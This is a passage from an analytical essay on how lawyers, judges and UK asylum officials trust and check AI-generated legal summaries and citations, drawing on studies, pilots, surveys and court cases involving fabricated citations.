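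Four Minnesota professors, including Schwarcz, ran a follow-up that Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* described in spring 2026. About 100 upper-level law students first synthesized a set of legal materials, with or without AI. Those who used AI did 50% to 70% better and finished sooner. All the students then applied the materials to a client's problem without AI, and those who had used it earlier still did better. This suggests that reading an AI's synthesis doesn't leave people with a poorer grasp of the law, at least over a single session.

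In the last stage, all the students used AI to revise their memos. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. Minnesota Law attributes the decline to AI replacing careful thought, which would be a form of over-reliance.

Luck in grading can explain part of this result. Memos with the highest first marks will tend to score lower the second time, and those with the lowest will tend to score higher, even if the revision changes nothing. Everyone used AI in this stage, so there was no group revising without it from which to estimate the size of this effect. A more direct test would be to have graders judge whether the passages students changed on the AI's advice were better before or after the change.

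### What an "AI" label does to ratings

Readers' attitudes to AI can affect their judgment before they have found any error. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024) tested this with 33 lawyers and 42 law students, recruited mainly through a Czech university. Everyone rated two short documents in which a tenant acknowledges a debt for unpaid rent. The researchers had written both, but they labelled one "AI-generated" and the other "human-crafted", and swapped the labels for half the participants.

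The label alone changed the average ratings for legal correctness, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter document | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| Longer document | 4.87 | 4.44 |
| Both | 4.69 | 4.21 |

Ratings of the language fell further, from 4.55 to 3.97. Participants generally preferred the longer document, but an AI label cancelled its advantage in correctness ratings over the shorter one. The label seemed to affect students more than lawyers. It lowered students' correctness ratings by 0.62 points and lawyers' by 0.31, though the study was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

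Participants' comments suggest that the label affected their view of the documents' style rather than their legal adequacy. Under either label, nobody denied that the documents met the legal requirements for acknowledging a debt. Participants complained about taste and form, such as "oddly worded" sentences. One wrote that the last paragraph of the document labeled as AI-written seemed artificial, but accepted that it contained the same information as the human one.

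Neither document contained a legal mistake, so the lower ratings show distrust that does not follow errors. A lawyer who marks down everything with an AI label is like Reader A in the previous section, but less confident.

However, suspicion of AI may have helped some participants notice, or at least report, a real error. The shorter document contained a deliberate grammatical error, a repeated Czech pronoun. Participants complained about it more often when the document carried the AI label, and they had no other complaints about grammar. Harasta and colleagues did not design the study to test this effect, and a repeated pronoun is much easier to spot than a misattributed finding. An experiment that planted the same legal error under both labels would show whether warning lawyers that AI wrote a summary helps them find errors or only lowers their opinion of it.

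Despite the low ratings, 93% of the participants in the study by Harasta and colleagues thought that AI could fully automate documents of this kind. Several reasoned that even an imperfect document would have the intended legal effect.

### Do legal readers over-rely on AI?

Warnings about AI in legal work often assume that lawyers accept its output too readily. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) argue that confident errors by AI meet uncritical users, and they report two sets of results. For the first, they gave 60 contract-law problems to three AI services in early 2026 and asked each service to rate its confidence out of ten. Meta AI gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least nine on 31.7% of the problems, compared with 15% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT, which was running GPT-5.2, a model since superseded. The prompt told each service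 to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have raised the confidence ratings.

The second set of results comes from a survey of 380 Indian law students. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times reported checking more often (4.2 out of 5) than those who had never encountered one (2.8). John and colleagues suggest that students learn to check after a bad experience. Checking could equally be what leads students to discover fabrications, because a student who never looks up a citation will rarely find out that it is fabricated.

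The survey measured only reported habits, and the students never saw the 60 answers. The study therefore cannot show whether they would have accepted the wrong ones, so its two parts together are not evidence of over-reliance.

Evidence about judges seems to contradict the warnings. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offence. US judges see these estimates when setting bail or sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had modest effects at most and that the evidence does not suggest judges rely on them too much.

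Judges often override the recommendations of risk-assessment tools. In the first randomised trial in a real court, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the risk scores followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but they were wrong about who would reoffend about as often as judges without the scores. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence fell over time. In one study of 62 judges, a minority did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of facts the algorithm did not have, such as aggravating circumstances.

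This is good evidence that judges don't automatically defer to a computer. It is weaker evidence against over-reliance, because researchers usually can't know which bail recommendations were wrong. If a judge jails a defendant whom the tool rated as dangerous, nobody can learn whether that person would have reoffended. A 70% agreement rate is similarly weak evidence about over-reliance, since it includes cases where the judge would have made the same decision without the score.

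Risk scores are also easier to resist than prose. A judge at a bail hearing has the charges and the defendant in front of her and can form her own view to weigh against the score. She may also depart from it for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as the seriousness of the offence. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a 300-page deposition often does so to avoid reading it. She has no independent view to compare with the sentence "The witness denied attending the meeting", and no policy reason to reject it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi limit their conclusions to risk assessment and deliberately exclude document generation.

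The Los Angeles trial is a better guide to summaries than the bail studies because the students were checking statements about documents and the researchers knew which statements were wrong. The trial supports a moderate version of the warning, since legal readers accepted some errors they would have avoided on their own but caught most of the assistant's errors when the evidence was one click away and they had time to look. Nobody has run the same comparison with summaries without quotations.

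It is also unclear how such habits change over months of use. The Virginia judges grew less responsive to their tool, but LSJ's *The Siren's Song of GenAI* describes a University of Wollongong study of generative AI in which initial caution gave way to misplaced trust in polished answers. These findings are compatible, because judges have reason to ignore a score that gives them little help, and users have reason to stop checking fluent answers when each check takes effort and usually finds nothing wrong.

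## Trust and checking in practice

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has tested AI summaries with officials who were deciding real cases. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, so that officials can get to know a case, or remember it, more quickly.

### The asylum pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week phases in two decision-making units:

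| Phase | Officials with summaries | Officials without | Replies to the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to June 2024 | 60 | 15 | 26 |
| September to October 2024 | 45 | 15 | 6 |

Officials logged 334 cases in the group with summaries and 95 in the comparison group. By their own reported times, those with summaries spent an average of 23 fewer minutes per case reviewing transcripts, a 32% saving, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The Home Office chose the units because they were available, and its evaluation does not describe random assignment, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

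The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some officials said in interviews that they saved little time because of the missing references, presumably since they had to search the transcript to confirm anything. In the survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information.

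Technical specialists checked every summary before an official saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. Of the officials who answered the survey, 23% were not fully confident in the summaries that remained.

### What the 9% and the 23% measure

The 9% is the share of summaries that were bad and the 23% is the share of officials who had doubts, so the higher second figure does not show that officials were suitably wary or too wary. An official who doubted one date in one summary may have given the same answer as one who doubted everything the tool wrote.

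The sample was also very small. The 23% is six of the 26 officials who replied in the first phase. Another 34 did not reply, and the Home Office discarded the six replies from the second phase. Even if the 26 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 42%.

The bigger problem is that officials never saw the summaries the specialists removed, so nobody knows whether they would have noticed the errors. The specialists may have missed some errors in the other 91%, but the Home Office published no comparison of those errors with the passages officials doubted. The pilot therefore cannot show whether officials' trust followed the errors. The department could find out, without putting any applicant at risk, by showing officials a mix of removed and sound summaries from closed cases and recording which statements they question.

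The 9% combines inaccuracies with omissions and depends on how serious a fault had to be before a specialist rejected the whole summary, so it is not a hallucination rate either. A strict claim-by-claim check would probably reveal faults in more than 9% of summaries, because a specialist might reasonably let a small slip pass.

The Home Office also checked the quality of a sample of decisions. A similar proportion passed in both groups, and reviewers did not blame the tool for any of the failures. This is mildly reassuring about the pilot as the department ran it, with the worst summaries already removed, but it is weak evidence about how the tool performs on its own.

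None of the officials interviewed thought that the summaries had influenced their decisions or could do so. But people are not good at judging whether something has influenced them. In the Los Angeles trial, some students seem to have accepted mistakes that they would have avoided without the assistant, and they probably did not know it.

A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers officials' questions from the department's country reports and gives references. In its pilot, 79% of the 39 officials who replied were confident that it represented the reports accurately. A similar share had full confidence in the summaries, which had no references. But the tools, users and questions all differed, so this is weak evidence that references don't affect confidence.

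### From the pilot to daily use

In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament on 20 April 2026, the Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026) gave both the 9% and the 23% under the heading "Error Rates", although only the 9% is an error rate. He added that the summarisation tool was not yet in operational use. Eight days later, he told Parliament that it had become operational on 27 April.

The second question was how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied that officials must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. For the policy search tool, the department also has ongoing expert testing and an inbox for reporting errors. It was still setting out a similar arrangement for the summaries on the day they went live.

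Norris did not mention specialists checking each summary before officials receive it, as they did in the pilot. If that check has stopped and the tool performs as it did in 2024, the specialists would have removed about one in eleven of the summaries that officials now receive.

The department's critics want it to suspend both tools. Alsherif and Deen (2026) report in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from the Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, that both run on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They argue that a final human decision is a weak safeguard when a model has selected what the human reads. Their statement that 23% of "caseworkers" lacked full confidence needs correcting, because the figure covers only the 26 who answered the survey.

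Alsherif and Deen also object that caseworkers do not have to check the summaries against the original material. The minister's statement that officials must read all the evidence does not quite contradict this, because an official can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line. Still, an official who reads the transcript properly would have a good chance of noticing a serious mistake.

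The duty to read everything is harder to reconcile with the time saving, because officials saved the 23 minutes when reviewing transcripts. They may have read just as well in less time, knowing from the summary what to look for, or they may have skimmed and relied on the summary for whatever they skipped. The pilot can't show which happened, and only the first explanation is compatible with the safeguard the minister described.

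Applicants cannot help find errors because, according to Alsherif and Deen, the Home Office does not tell them that it is using AI, and they cannot see or correct the summaries of their own interviews. They would be the most likely to notice a wrong date or a missing threat. Officials have an inbox for reporting errors, but it collects only those they notice themselves.

### Invented cases in court filings

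Courts see some of the errors that users miss. In the best-known early example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Since then, courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material fabricated by AI, according to a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

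The British barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar collection for the UK. He knew of two or three cases in February 2025. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) reported a total of 76 on 3 September 2026, and the total reached 100 eight weeks later. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or law-firm teams, with the other 18% mixed or unclear. The collection includes suspected and disputed incidents, and Lee warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI.

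Experienced, well-resourced firms also make these mistakes. LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026) describes *Cork v Smith*, in which a judge in London found that the international firm Pinsent Masons had misled the court twice. The firm first supplied fictitious citations. It then used AI to draft a letter explaining the error, and the letter was inaccurate too. The firm referred itself to the solicitors' regulator. John and colleagues suggested that students learn to check after meeting a fabricated citation, but Pinsent Masons failed to catch the errors in its letter despite the recent embarrassment of its own fictitious citations.

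The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor who cited a non-existent case to the High Court. Two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. If so, a lawyer can rely on AI without choosing to open an AI tool.

These cases prove that checking sometimes fails, but a count of them cannot show how often. Consider two imaginary legal systems:

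| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts containing an invented case | 10,000 | 200 |
| Drafts corrected before filing | 9,900 | 100 |
| Faulty filings | 100 | 100 |

Users in system A catch 99% of the faulty drafts and those in system B catch half, yet both systems produce 100 faulty filings. The databases record something close to the number of faulty filings, shown in the bottom row. Nobody collects the figures in the other two rows, because a lawyer who deletes an invented case from a draft has no reason to report it.

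The databases also miss faulty filings that nobody notices. One judge surveyed by Jaitley and colleagues had between 3,500 and 5,500 cases open at a time, and thought it unlikely that they would discover an invented case unless the opposing lawyer pointed it out. A rising count can therefore come from worse checking, from courts and opponents looking harder, or from wider use of AI, which has certainly occurred.

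Errors in summaries of real cases are even less likely to be discovered, because looking up the case does not reveal them and automatic checkers still miss some. Many summaries also never reach a court. If a deposition summary wrongly reports that a witness denied attending a meeting, a client may settle on poor terms without anyone outside the firm seeing the error.

In July 2025, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion because it contained fabricated quotations, mischaracterised rulings and statements falsely attributed to the defendants. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) cites the opinion as an example of hallucination. The false attributions resemble errors that a bad summary of a case file would contain. They came to light in a public document that the parties had every reason to read closely, unlike a private summary.

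Most of the filings come from people without lawyers, so their habits matter too. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 Reddit accounts of using AI for legal problems and 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority of people compared several models' answers, and some asked other Reddit users before acting, but most accounts did not mention checking at all. The study infers that people acted on the advice because it sounded like a lawyer and reassured them. That may be right, but someone writing about a problem with their landlord could easily leave out that they had looked up the statute.

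### What lawyers and judges report

Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 47% of attorneys at law firms used AI at least three times a week, up from 27% a year earlier. Law360's *The 2026 AI Survey* (2026) reports that 73% of these frequent users viewed AI positively in 2025, but that the group was more neutral in 2026, with 44% seeing both pros and cons. This does not necessarily mean that anyone's opinion fell, since many people who joined the group in 2026 may have been sceptics whose firms had started to expect them to use AI.

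A survey of more than 250 legal professionals by the recruiter Paragon Legal found a similar mixture of use and doubt. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds* reports that only one in five had high trust in AI-generated legal work, 42% had little or none, and 67% had overridden or corrected it. Most respondents had therefore caught something they thought was wrong, but the survey could not count the errors they missed.

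In Britain, *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that 83% of lawyers were concerned about errors and hallucinations, while one in ten described themselves as dependent on AI. LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, which probably draws on the same survey, found that 81% felt more comfortable with AI grounded in legal sources, up from 70% a year before. LexisNexis sells this kind of AI. The preference is reasonable, since retrieval reduced hallucinations in the 2024 tests of research tools, but feeling comfortable with a type of tool doesn't help lawyers tell which of its answers need checking.

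Firms seem to expect junior lawyers to do much of the checking. According to the ABA Journal's *New lawyers are expected to be AI savvy, new study shows*, 76% of attorneys in a Bloomberg Law survey expected law graduates to be able to check citations in AI-generated material, while only 14% expected them to be skilled at writing prompts.

The December 2025 survey of US federal judges by Jaitley and colleagues provides the best evidence on judges because it used a random sample. Judges preferred products made for lawyers. At work, 38.4% had used Westlaw's AI research tools and 28.6% had used ChatGPT. One judge wanted to use AI in Lexis or Westlaw because those products could be trusted to find real cases. They mostly do, but they may still describe those cases incorrectly.

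Some judges trust AI more with summaries than with legal questions. One discouraged it for legal analysis but encouraged it for summarising data, and another allowed it only for summarising voluminous material inside Westlaw or Lexis. A third called it a huge time saver for summarising trial transcripts and finding specific testimony. Lee and See call trust that varies by task functional specificity, and it is sensible if the tool performs better on the tasks it is trusted with. These judges did not describe testing whether it does. Another judge had heard from a colleague about an AI transcript summary that included a witness who never testified. The story is second-hand and may be exceptional, but it shows that AI can invent content even when summarising a document it has been given.

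Several judges had rules about checking. One required independent verification of everything AI produced, and another treated citing an invented case as grounds for dismissal. Rules like the second target invented cases, which are the easiest errors to find. One judge had a subtler worry about glossing over nuance when assigning work to people, and thought AI multiplied the risk. A summary that omits a condition or exception loses that kind of nuance.

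Jaitley and colleagues did not ask how often judges or their clerks checked AI output, so these comments are the only evidence on this. A third of judges permitted AI in their chambers, 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it, and 24.1% had no official policy. Nearly half said the court administration had not offered them any training.

The answers also show that self-reports can be unreliable. When asked about named products, 38.4% of judges said they had never used any of them at work, but 51% said they did not use AI in their work when the next question asked about tasks. Fifteen judges reported using a product and then said they did not use AI, including three who had just reported using a tool weekly. Reports of checking are unlikely to be more reliable, since judges face more professional pressure to say they check. Because the response rate was low, the results may also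 over-represent judges with strong views about AI.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

Joshua Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that lawyers often gain very little from AI because they have to check its output. He bases this on two features of AI, its disconnection from reality and its lack of transparency, and on lawyers' duties of honesty, including the duty not to mislead the court. He argues that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to verify the output by hand.

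The net value of AI is then the efficiency gain minus the cost of verification, a definition Xira quotes from the paper. According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, Yuvaraj thinks automatic checkers don't solve the problem, because they may have the same flaws as the tools they check. He calls his argument a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

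An invented example shows when the hypothesis would hold. Suppose a deposition takes 300 minutes to read, and an AI summary of it takes ten minutes and contains 40 claims. Checking a claim takes two minutes with a page reference and ten without.

| What the lawyer does | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Reads the deposition, without AI | 300 |
| Reads the summary and checks every claim, with references | 90 |
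| Reads the summary and checks every claim, without references | 410 |
| Reads the summary and checks only the ten most doubtful claims, without references | 110 |
| Reads the summary, then the whole deposition to look for omissions | 310 |

Checking every claim in a summary without references takes longer than working without the summary. With references, it takes less time. Checking only the claims that seem doubtful also saves time, but this works only if the ten claims the lawyer picks include the errors. The paradox is therefore strongest for readers whose trust does not follow errors, since they must check everything to be safe. It is also strong for omissions, which references do not reveal.

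Williams makes a similar point based on the professional rules. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 permits less verification when earlier testing gives a lawyer a "reasonable basis" for relying on a tool's results. A lawyer with no error rates for her tool and task has no such basis, so she must check everything or accept a significant risk. Past experience may not help much, because a model's performance can change even under the same version name. On this view, better published testing could remove part of the paradox even if the models didn't improve.

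Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) offers the sharpest criticism. Writing from a practitioner's standpoint, the critic objects that Yuvaraj has no studies timing lawyers at work. The critic also argues that verification isn't new, since lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos, and that editing a rough draft is faster than starting from nothing. The complaint about evidence is fair, but the claim that lawyers verify everything anyway fits badly with the critic's next point, that many litigators don't read the cases they cite. If that is true, properly checking AI output would be new work for those litigators, even if they should have been reading the cases all along.

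One reader's reply defends the paradox by pointing to invented cases. A lawyer can confirm a real case by finding it, but may search for a long time before concluding that an invented one doesn't exist. This argument was stronger before lookup tools existed. The free tool that Hicks describes matches citations against a collection of more than 18 million, though the citation-checking tests showed that a person still has to search when a match fails. The same reader notes that the burden of checking also includes whatever the AI has left out, and lookup tools don't help with that.

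The paradox does not hold for at least one task. Students with the Default Assistant in the Los Angeles trial worked about a quarter faster, including any checking they did, without losing accuracy, so it is hard to argue that honest verification would have cancelled the gain. But the assistant supplied a quotation for each answer, which puts it near the second row of the table above. The one-sentence summaries that Nielsen and colleagues tested came without quotations and saved no measurable time.

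The 23 minutes saved per case in the asylum pilot covers only the officials' time and leaves out the specialists who checked every summary first. The Home Office has not published how long those checks took. To find missing information, the specialists would have had to go through the transcript, which took officials without summaries about 72 minutes. If the checks took more than about 23 minutes per case, the pilot used more staff time than it saved. Dropping them would restore the saving but send officials the 9% of summaries that were faulty.

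Lawyers report benefits from using AI. In a 2026 survey by 8am, which sells software to law firms, 94% of respondents had noticed time savings and better work, and 38% said AI saved them up to five hours a week, according to the ABA Journal. These answers can't test the paradox, because a lawyer who checks nothing will save the most time and may never learn which errors she missed.

AI use can also create work for other people. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that productivity figures usually count only the person who uses the AI, while judges, colleagues and clients have to check or reject what that person passes on. One of the federal judges said that people without lawyers now use AI to file long pleadings that look sophisticated but are often frivolous, which multiplies the work for the judge and the law clerks. A litigant who saved an afternoon this way would truthfully report a saving, even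 if the opponent and the court each lost an afternoon.
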